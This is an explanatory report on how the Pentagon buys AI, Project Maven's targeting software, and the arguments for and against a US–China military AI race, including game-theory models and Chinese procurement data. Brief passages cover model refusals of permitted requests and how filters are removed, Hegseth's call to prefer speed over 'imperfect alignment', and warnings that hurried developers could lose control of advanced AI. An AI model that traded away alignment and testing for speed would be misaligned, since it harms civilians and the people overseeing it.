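# AI companies as defence contractors and the US–China arms-race argument

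## How the Pentagon buys technology, and from whom

The US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, buys nearly all its weapons and much of its software from private companies. (Since September 2025 it has also called itself the Department of War.) The largest share of its contract money still goes to a few arms manufacturers. Newer suppliers include AI companies that prepare training data, such as Scale AI, those that build military software, such as Palantir, and developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Many of their executives, and many of the officials who buy from them, defend the change by arguing that the United States is in an AI arms race with China and cannot win it with its ordinary way of buying. Judging that argument requires knowing how the Pentagon ordinarily buys and how these companies came to sell to the military.

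### From requirement to steady money

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the defence acquisition system as a process based on statute and regulation that covers design, engineering, testing, use and disposal. The process starts when a service such as the Army writes a requirement, which states what its forces cannot do and what a new system would have to achieve. Large requirements used to pass through a central review, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, which defence secretary Pete Hegseth has abolished. Bernice Yeung, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, reports that critics often blamed the review for fixing fine details before anyone could buy or build anything.

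The requirement then needs a budget line. Officials include the money in the Pentagon's plan, the President sends the plan to Congress, and Congress passes two laws, one authorising programmes and the other funding them. PolicyRisk, an unsigned online reference, puts the lag between drafting a budget and spending it at 18 to 24 months. The President's request can also be late. It is legally due by the first Monday in February, but the request for fiscal 2026 reached Congress between 2 May and 26 June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*.

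Once it expects funding, the service invites bids and publishes its scoring criteria. Companies write long proposals and, on many contracts, share their accounts to show that the price is fair. A losing bidder can protest the award and delay the work for months. The largest weapons also go through three formal reviews, Milestones A, B and C, at which officials judge the proposed solution, the maturity of the technology and the readiness for production. The service usually starts buying in quantity only after Milestone C, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes.

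Every supplier hopes to end this process with a programme of record, which *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) defines as a long-term programme with dedicated funding in the defence budget. Congress still votes on the money each year, so funding isn't guaranteed. But someone has to make the case for stopping a programme of record, whereas a supplier without one has to find a new sponsor every year.

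The awkward stage in selling to the Pentagon comes between the prototype and the full order. An office can often pay for a prototype out of research money over which it has some discretion. Buying the finished product for a whole service takes a different kind of money, from a budget line that somebody had to request before anyone knew whether the prototype would work. Suppose a start-up proves its drone-navigation software in March 2027. The request for fiscal 2028 is already with Congress, so the first budget that could include a new line is the one for fiscal 2029, which starts in October 2028. The company must pay its staff for nineteen months before that money could arrive, and for longer if Congress is late. People in the trade call this gap the "valley of death". A large manufacturer can cover it with income from other contracts, while a start-up has to ask its investors for more money.

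These steps exist to let rivals compete, check prices, catch equipment that does not work and keep Congress in control of the money. Even officials in a hurry see some use in them. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that when Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered a fast-growing AI system on to the formal route in March 2026, he argued that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Still, both parties have long complained that the process is slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) describes more than a decade of reform attempts, which some analysts credit with improvements and others think have achieved little. The latest round, in 2025, relies on other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most standard contracting rules.

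### Reading a contract figure

A prime contractor deals directly with the Pentagon and hires subcontractors for parts of the work. The five largest primes are Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract obligations, the money the government has legally committed to pay. The 15 highest-valued defence start-ups tripled their contract dollars between fiscal 2022 and 2025 but still received less than 1% of the total, according to the acquisition newsletter *Headlines*.

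Press releases usually give a contract's ceiling, the most that the government may spend over the contract's life, rather than its obligations, and the two can be very far apart. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Toh and Ayoub report that the work produced no effective prototype and that the Army has since reassigned the contract to Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. Counting the full $22 billion as military spending on AI would therefore include money for headsets that no soldier received. Yet the contract is the first example Toh and Ayoub give for their own estimate that AI-related programmes could cost more than $75 billion.

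### Silicon Valley and the Pentagon

Defence money helped to build the technology industry, which later tended to avoid working with the Pentagon. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957, made silicon chips under military contracts, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for much of the early work on computing and the internet.

Accounts of the break between commercial innovation and defence usually begin with a Pentagon dinner in the autumn of 1993. William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told about two dozen defence executives there to expect a lasting fall in military spending now that the Cold War was over. The industry calls the dinner "the Last Supper". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, two decades of mergers reduced more than 75 firms to the five that now dominate. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, dates the break to that dinner and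 concludes that the Pentagon must deregulate and speed up its buying.

Sankar, whose company sells to the Pentagon, attributes too much to the dinner. Mergers among arms manufacturers do not explain why software firms stayed away. The simplest explanation is that consumer products were more lucrative in the 1990s and remained so after the dot-com crash. Politics also played a part. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 set technology companies against the government over surveillance, and a few years later Apple refused to unlock a gunman's iPhone for the FBI. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom the Bulletin interviewed, stresses the Pentagon's own choices, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan absorbed its budget and attention. Sankar's complaint about procedure does have some basis, though. A Clinton-era law requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before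 it builds its own, and in 2016 Palantir had to sue under that law to win an Army contract.

Ash Carter, defence secretary under President Obama, went to Stanford University in April 2015 to repair relations with the technology industry. He announced a new office, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which would sign contracts with technology firms in months instead of the usual years. It opened in Mountain View, less than four miles from Google. The Pentagon can dictate terms to the builders of aircraft carriers because it is the only American buyer, but it had little bargaining power with software companies. Lauren Dailey, one of the unit's procurement specialists, later said that to such a company the Pentagon was "not even an important minority buyer". Her solution was the other transaction agreement. After about three years the office had awarded 104 contracts worth $354 million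 and dropped "Experimental" from its name. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) now has a budget of nearly $1 billion.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon's best-known AI programme, Project Maven, began in 2017 under the official name Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never seen. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, has said that his people spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. To help analysts keep up, Maven used computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. It was first used to help monitor the Islamic State group.

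Google was an early partner. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against the work, some resigned, and the company let its contract lapse. It also banned the use of its AI for weapons, but dropped the ban in 2025. Other suppliers continued the project, though accounts differ on who they were and when they joined. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says Palantir stepped in shortly after Google left, while Toh and Ayoub say Palantir worked on the pilot alongside Google from the start. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also lists Anduril, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among those that continued the work, though Anthropic did not exist in 2018 and joined only through a partnership with Palantir in November 2024.

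Maven now does much more than analyse video. Its main product is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. In the Pentagon demonstrations that CSIS describes, a vision model marks a possible target with a yellow box. The user selects it, and the software ranks the aircraft or weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says that before Maven, staff did this across eight or nine systems and moved information between them by hand.

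Maven has spread quickly. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million over five years to bring the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised that limit to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official at a conference as saying that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. The war with Iran took place between those months, and Stanley told the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38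 days.

It is hard to tell how much of that is due to Maven. A count of targets doesn't show how many strikes depended on the software, or how many hit what they should have hit. The best public comparison comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that result holds outside exercises, targeting needs far fewer staff. But the comparison measures output, and Toh and Ayoub object that many claims for such systems remain untested and that operators may defer too readily to the software's recommendations.

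Responsibility for Maven has shifted several times within the Pentagon. In 2022 officials began to split it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which also signed the main agreements with the AI labs. In his memo of 9 March 2026, Feinberg consolidated the Maven Smart System under the CDAO and directed officials to make it a programme of record by the end of September. The Pentagon now treats it as permanent and asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to expand access in fiscal 2027. It is less clear whether Maven became a programme of record on time. In August an official would say only that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). In November the Pentagon renamed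 the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, and its spokespersons would not confirm who ran Maven, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

### Models, refusals and usage policies

Much of Maven's work takes place on classified networks, which are government computer networks cleared for secret information and separate from the public internet. Until October 2026, Marines could reach Maven only through one of these, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet), according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Engineers have to install and secure a company's product inside the government's systems before it can run on these networks, so for some time Maven had only one supplier of language models, Anthropic, which provided its model Claude.

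Claude is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Maven's vision software is narrower, because its developers train it on particular kinds of image for particular tasks. A language model such as Claude starts from web text, books, computer code and much else. It is a very large set of numbers that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In training, a program feeds the model text, compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. After trillions of such predictions, the model can write, translate, program and summarise. At this stage it has no consistent pattern of behaviour, and may continue a recipe for nerve gas as readily as a cooking recipe.

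Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on material chosen for a purpose. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or have people or other models score its replies, and adjust its numbers to make good replies more likely. Fine-tuning can fit a model to a specialism such as intelligence reports. It is also the source of most refusals. The training material includes dangerous requests for which the preferred reply is to decline, and the model extends this pattern to new requests. Some harmful requests still get through, and some legitimate ones are refused because they resemble harmful ones, which is a particular problem for a customer that routinely deals with explosives and targets. The share of requests that a model declines is its refusal rate. Developers can also add filters that block certain requests or answers, and these are easier to remove than refusals learned in training.

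A usage policy is a supplier's written rules on what customers may do with its model, and it binds them through the contract. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon, for example, restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The model's behaviour need not match the policy. Claude might summarise intercepted messages with no indication of whether the surveillance that collected them was permissible, and it might decline a question about blast damage that the contract plainly allows. Since the contract already allows the question, preventing that refusal would require changing the model or the filters around it.

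## The arms-race argument and the case against it

Executives and officials usually make the arms-race argument in pieces, spread over testimony, manifestos, advertisements and memoranda. Assembled, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will decide which side has the military advantage.
2. China is close to the United States in AI, or is moving faster.
3. Commercial firms have the technology, and the Pentagon and its traditional suppliers do not.
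4. The Pentagon buys too slowly to get that technology to its forces in time.

Therefore the United States must buy military AI faster, from commercial firms and under lighter rules.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions: that the purchasing rules cause much of the delay, and that removing them would do less harm than the delay does. Critics mostly dispute the claims about China and the assumption about harm.

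### Who argues what

An early official version of the argument came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. In 2021 the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI race rhetoric, and two others.

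Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, stated the military premise in July 2023, when he told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest and best "wins", as Time reported. He added that China was spending three times as much as the United States on developing AI tools. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". In the accompanying letter, which Scale AI published, he wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were, and that China's government outspent America's by about ten to one on putting AI to use. The two spending ratios measure different things, and the letter contains no breakdown of the second.

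In a talk that May, Wang explained why a small lead might matter so much (transcript in CSIS, *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025). A military that uses an AI system collects data on how the system performs. Developers use the data to improve it, so an early adopter could pull steadily away from a late one. Wang thought there "might be some winner-take-all sort of dynamic". As evidence that China was already racing, he cited more than 81 contracts that its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, had signed with AI companies in the previous year.

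Yet the five steps in Wang's letter concern spending, the workforce, government data, energy and a regulatory framework that includes testing standards, and have little to do with purchasing rules. The first step is to spend more and spend differently. Leading technology companies, he wrote, put about 60% of their AI investment into computing power, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the government puts roughly 90% into algorithms. When his host at CSIS asked what the Pentagon should change, Wang put shared computing and data infrastructure first. He said the department had already created faster ways to buy, but too few offices used them.

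The case against the rules themselves comes mainly from Palantir's chief technology officer. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Sankar (2025) told senators that procurement was broken just when the country needed it to deter its enemies. He attached *The Defense Reformation*, an October 2024 essay in which he declares a "hot Cold War II", calls China a peer and blames America's weakness on monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Before the Berlin Wall fell, he writes, defence specialists received only 6% of spending on major weapons, because firms such as Chrysler made missiles as well as cars. He says specialists now receive 86% and have no commercial customers to force them to be efficient. Sankar also criticises cost-plus contracts, which repay a supplier's costs and add a fee, because the supplier gains nothing by finishing early or cheaply. He concedes that they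 may suit aircraft carriers but thinks they are wrong for 95% of purchases.

Sankar's proposals go well beyond deregulation. He wants officials to be able to move money between projects within two months instead of two years. The combatant commands would control some of the budget, perhaps 5%, so that the armed services have to compete for their business. He would have several programmes work on the same problem at once, because he regards duplication as insurance, and would drop the formal statement of requirements, arguing that "the only requirement is winning". Very little of this depends on AI, since his main worry is that American factories cannot produce ships and ammunition quickly enough.

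Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, adds a moral claim. Transformer quotes him as saying that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". In his book *The Technological Republic* (2025), quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he accuses a generation of founders of speaking of lofty purposes while building photo-sharing apps. If he is right, military work is a duty for engineers as well as a commercial opportunity.

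The Trump administration has adopted most of the argument. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House announced a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Hegseth applied the idea to the armed forces in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, he described the change as a race fuelled by America's commercial AI companies. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the memorandum's most contentious sentence, in which Hegseth told commanders to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what its makers or users intend.

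Hegseth also extended the argument from buying to testing. In a speech that month, he said the department would now treat four kinds of barrier as operational risks, according to a Pentagon news story on the Air University website. These were barriers to data sharing, authority to operate (permission to run software on a government network), test and evaluation, and contracting. The Daily Signal's *Hegseth Declares War on Pentagon Bureaucracy* reports that, speaking at SpaceX, he complained that the United States had run a "peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race".

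Officials sometimes say that the United States is ahead rather than behind. In his strategy, Hegseth tells the military to "build on its lead". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump insisting in September 2026 that "we are leading China, and all others". These statements are compatible with a race, because a country that is ahead can reasonably fear losing its lead. But such a country also has some time to spare, and could use part of it for testing.

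### A game with two countries

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show which claims matter most. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to hold back, testing military AI fully before fielding it, or to rush, fielding it early with less testing. The numbers that follow are invented.

Each country scores 10 if both hold back. A country that rushes alone gains 4 points from its lead, and its rival loses 4. If both rush, neither gets a lead. A country that rushes also loses 2 points from accidents and failures, whatever its rival does. Each cell gives the American score first and the Chinese score second.

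| | China holds back | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **US rushes** | 12, 6 | 8, 8 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 12 by rushing and 10 by holding back. If China rushes, the United States scores 8 by rushing and 6 by holding back. Rushing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries rush and score 8, although both would have scored 10 if both had held back. Trust does not solve this, because the United States would do better by rushing even if it were certain that China would hold back.

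Playing the game repeatedly can solve this problem. Suppose the countries play many rounds, and each stops holding back for good once the other has rushed. A country that rushes first gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in every later one, so holding back is worthwhile if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. But this requires each side to see what the other has done, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

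With one number changed, a lead is worth only 1 point to the country that has it, perhaps because spies will soon copy the technology, while a country that falls behind still loses 4.

| | China holds back | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 6, 9 |
| **US rushes** | 9, 6 | 8, 8 |

If China holds back, the United States does best by holding back too, which earns it 10 points instead of 9. If China rushes, the United States still does best by rushing, which earns it 8 points instead of 6. Mutual restraint is now stable, since neither country gains by abandoning it alone, but a race is stable too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

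Here the best choice does depend on how likely the United States thinks China is to hold back. Let *p* be that probability. Holding back gives the United States an average of 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*), and rushing gives it 9*p* + 8(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is greater than two-thirds. An American government that thought Chinese restraint 60% likely would rush, even though it would prefer that neither country did. China's government could reason in the same way, and the two countries would then race even though neither wanted to.

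Which game the countries are in depends on the gain from leading, the loss from falling behind and the penalty for rushing. If the gain and the loss both exceed the penalty, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the penalty exceeds the gain but not the loss, it is a stag hunt. If the penalty exceeds both, a country does better to hold back whatever its rival does. For example, suppose mutual restraint yields 10 for each country, the gain and the loss are both 4, and the penalty is 5. Rushing then yields 9 instead of 10 against a restrained rival, and 5 instead of 6 against a rushing one.

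If the United States believes that China seeks dominance and would exploit any advantage, its expected loss from falling behind is larger. If it believes that China will rush regardless, *p* falls to zero, and it rushes even if it would have preferred mutual restraint. It moves towards restraint if it thinks that China mainly fears falling behind, would match American caution and could quickly copy an American lead. Wang's winner-take-all dynamic, by contrast, makes both the gain and the loss very large. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment amounts to a claim that falling behind would do more harm than rushing.

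Rendall and colleagues think it is far more dangerous to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and to the superintelligence that might follow. They worry most that hurried developers could lose control of such a system, in which case "winning" would be no protection. They also cite other researchers who think that espionage would soon erase any lead, and the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent attacker. If these claims are correct, a lead is less useful and rushing is more dangerous than those in the race suppose. But the claims apply mainly to the race to build more capable models. The Pentagon's decision to field an existing targeting tool six months early poses smaller risks, mainly to soldiers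 and to civilians near the target.

Some changes carry no such risk. If the Pentagon can cut six months of paperwork from a contract without losing any testing, it should do so even if China holds back, because only changes that give something up need the threat from China to justify them. Much of what Sankar wants, such as letting officials move money within two months, could also carry no such risk, though it would weaken Congress's control of spending.

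### Whether race talk creates the race

In the stag hunt, if one country convinces its rival that it will rush, the rival will rush too. International relations scholars call the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which measures one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that American policy could provoke it to start.

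Some evidence supports critics of the arms-race argument. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for the technology, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The country's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI only cautiously, saying that China will "explore development paths" for it. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant told Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, that the opening line of the White House plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. This is only one conversation, but it suggests how American rhetoric can weaken the case for safety in China. Rhodium Group, a research firm,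 describes a related "snowball effect", in which American technology controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a more sweeping version of the objection, which calls the US–China race largely "a fiction" that Western speakers promote. On this view, the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats talk of a race as a political tool that discourages regulation at home and reduces international agreements to statements of principle. Unlike the sweeping version, it finds that people in China also use this tool, though less prominently.

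Defenders of the race argument can answer that China's AI plans came before American fears of a race and would have gone ahead even if Washington had stayed silent. China published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and according to Transformer itself, American fears of losing a race date from that plan. Wang says that by 2018 Chinese planners were already describing AI as a "leapfrog" technology that would let them overtake Western defences if they invested more heavily.

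Each side is partly right, because they are discussing different races. AGI's minor place in Chinese plans is evidence against a race to superintelligence. It is little evidence of whether the People's Liberation Army is buying software to find targets or plan operations. Wang's 81 contracts, if the count is accurate, concern that second question. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, separated the two issues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He denied that an AI arms race existed but accepted that countries were competing in military AI. He also warned that belief in an arms race could lead them to cut corners on testing.

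### What winning would mean

People who believe the United States must win the AI race disagree about what winning means. According to Transformer, senior officials under President Biden came to think that the first country to build AGI might gain a permanent advantage, so they tried to slow China by restricting its supply of chips. Several of Trump's advisers have rejected the idea that AGI is near. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, selling chips abroad, even to China, could help America win. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* makes a similar distinction between military victory, which favours secrecy and strict controls, and economic victory, which it compares to securing oil.

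The definition of winning affects what the Pentagon should do. If winning means reaching AGI first, the Pentagon's purchases matter little, because private investors pay for most of the research. If it means getting other countries to adopt American technology, sales to the US military are useful mainly as a reference for foreign customers. The speed of defence contracting is central only if winning means getting AI to soldiers, as Wang told Congress. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which participants criticised the strategy for assuming that a lead in technology automatically becomes a military advantage.

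One obvious reply is that two states can be in an arms race without agreeing on what it would mean to win. Each can fear falling behind, and that fear alone can justify buying faster. Doubts about AGI can strengthen this case. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics, among them Fearon and Scharre, expect brilliant ideas to move slowly through procurement, production and everyday practice. If adoption is the bottleneck, Sankar is right to focus on it.

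Governments usually defend wartime exceptions to their rules as temporary. But Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future", so the lighter rules he justifies by that race have no natural end date and need to work as permanent rules.

### Speakers with a stake

Many of those who warn of an AI arms race would profit from the response to it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. Toh and Ayoub object that industry leaders increasingly help shape how the government buys, tests and oversees products in which they have a financial stake.

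The policies that companies derive from the race tend to match what they sell. Wang, whose company supplied training data, wanted the government to spend a share on data three times as large as the share it now spends on data and computing power combined. Sankar wants the Pentagon to obey the commercial-products law under which Palantir once sued the Army. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the White House plan, and cited the need to beat China as a reason to speed up data-centre construction, loosen copyright restrictions and increase the government's use of AI. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official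 later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

None of this makes the premises false, since a supplier may profit from a real threat, and people who understand a new technology well often work for the companies that make it. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, acknowledges that critics dismiss Wang's ideas as "self-interested hype" and calls that view a huge mistake, given what the United States could lose by ignoring AI. Wang's history also suggests that he believes what he says. He recalled at CSIS that investors were sceptical and some employees left when he took Scale AI into defence work.

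Critics of the arms-race argument have sponsors too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and reports that the same foundation paid for think-tank work and fellowships that helped to shape the Biden administration's China policy. The magazine named the foundation despite having a financial reason to treat it gently.

A speaker's interest is a good reason to check the figures, especially those that only the speaker supplies, such as Wang's ten-to-one ratio. It is also a reason to examine separately whether the threat justifies the proposed remedy. Even if China spends ten times as much on adopting AI, it does not follow that the Pentagon should divide its budget as a technology company does, or that it should test less.

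### Speed and reliability

A military that buys quickly may buy things that do not work. Toh and Ayoub cite the autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine, which made frequent errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic electronic jamming. Ukraine relied on them only to a limited extent, which limited the damage. They fear worse results if the US military builds equally unreliable tools into its main combat functions. They also report that the Pentagon has sharply reduced its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians, which would make such failures harder to catch.

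Hegseth's measures of success add to the concern. He ordered the CDAO to define "deployment velocity metrics" for its leading AI projects within 30 days and to report on them at least monthly. Inkstick, a foreign-policy magazine, objects that under his strategy the Pentagon measures success by the rate of adoption, not reliability or performance. A programme manager whose superiors see speed figures every month but reliability figures less often or never has a reason to postpone a difficult test.

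Engineers of nuclear and defence systems have long worked to agreed limits on how much risk a system may pose. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of critical systems, and Sarah Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies have used a supposed arms race to replace those limits with vaguer and weaker ones of their own. They say hurried adoption harms national security by putting less safe and less secure systems into military use.

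Advocates of speed reply that delay also kills people, and that the methods AI would replace are unreliable too. Christian Brose of Anduril has described service members managing a dozen chat windows and copying information by hand from one machine to another, which he calls slow and prone to error. In a second reply, Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens argues that investment in defence technology deters unnecessary wars. If he is right, an untested system could save lives without anyone using it, but an adversary is unlikely to fear a weapon it knows is unreliable.

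The second reply is that speed and testing are compatible. Wang told CSIS that the Pentagon should deploy AI very quickly, but "with the right test and evaluation". He recommended running a model through many simulated situations before deployment and then monitoring it in use, since some failures appear only in the real world. Scale AI sells such testing, but the method is still sensible. His recommendation also conflicts with Hegseth's decision to list test and evaluation among the barriers to remove. Wang's own priorities are less clear, since he told Albergotti in January 2025 that safety "is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

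Sankar would have several suppliers build competing products at the same time, so that use reveals the better one. This works well when failures are easy to see and do little harm. Users of a logistics program that orders the wrong spare parts can report the fault and switch to a rival. But if a targeting program mistakes a family's car for a military vehicle, the error may never be corrected this way, because the people who know about it are dead or have no way to report it.

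## What is known of China's military AI and its suppliers

People who say that China is close to the United States in military AI, or moving faster, may mean that its armed forces are buying a lot of AI, that its models are nearly as good as American ones, or that new weapons reach its troops sooner. The public evidence on purchases and models is incomplete but useful. The evidence on speed is poor, even though the most quoted figure is about speed.

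The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its programme to build AI into its operations and strategy "intelligentization". The research organisation RAND (2026) describes this as a top priority of President Xi Jinping and part of the PLA's effort to match or surpass the US military by mid-century.

### Military-civil fusion

A handful of state-owned groups build almost all of China's major weapons. Curriden (2023) told a congressional commission in *The Chinese Acquisition Process* that most of them are effectively monopolies in their fields. Their contracts with the PLA have been perfunctory, and most have traditionally guaranteed a profit of 5% over costs. The PLA posts officers to the factories to check quality, but the factories have traditionally paid those officers' salaries and often hire them when they retire. Sankar's complaints about cost-plus contracts and weak competition in America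 apply at least as well to China.

Military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work, partly for their technology and partly to make the state-owned defence groups compete. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to also produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi has since opened more military contracts to civilian bidders. The government also offers subsidies and tax incentives to firms that adapt their products for military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, but their aims seem unchanged.

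Some of this buying is public. A military unit posts a request for proposals describing what it wants, and companies bid. The unit then posts an award notice, which names the winner, usually gives the price and lists up to three bidders. Some notices instead announce a purchase from a single supplier without competition.

### Who wins the contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They first searched for notices using Chinese keywords, then checked each one with a second keyword search of its title and with an OpenAI model. When the two checks disagreed, a person decided. Their broad definition of "AI-related" covers language models and target recognition, but also drones, virtual-reality training systems, data collection and hardware that might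 run AI.

In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers studied the 338 that won two or more, counting subsidiaries with their parent organisations, and sorted them by self-reported ownership.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
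| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

(The figure of 410 is an estimate from the total value, the average value and the share of contracts without a published price.)

Companies that report no state ownership won nearly half of these contracts but only 26% of the disclosed money, while state-owned companies took 63%. The PLA therefore looks much more open to newcomers when measured by number of contracts than by money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won the most contracts, 92, followed by the state electronics group CETC with 90. iFlytek Digital, which supplies speech and translation software, won the most among the newer companies, with 20.

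A company can also report no state ownership and still have close ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016 by a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, received large investments from two regional governments. Its sale of the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. Military-civil fusion seems to have worked here, though the founder and some of the money came from the state.

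The 2,090 notices that include a price total $535.5 million over two years. That figure leaves out classified contracts, and a company that does well in public tenders can go on to win others by invitation only. Comparing it with US spending would therefore be misleading, even though the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request for Maven alone is nearly three times as large. The notices are much better evidence of what the PLA buys, and from whom, than of how much it spends. A 2021 CSET study estimated that the PLA and the US military were investing roughly equal amounts in AI, but it predates both countries' interest in large language models.

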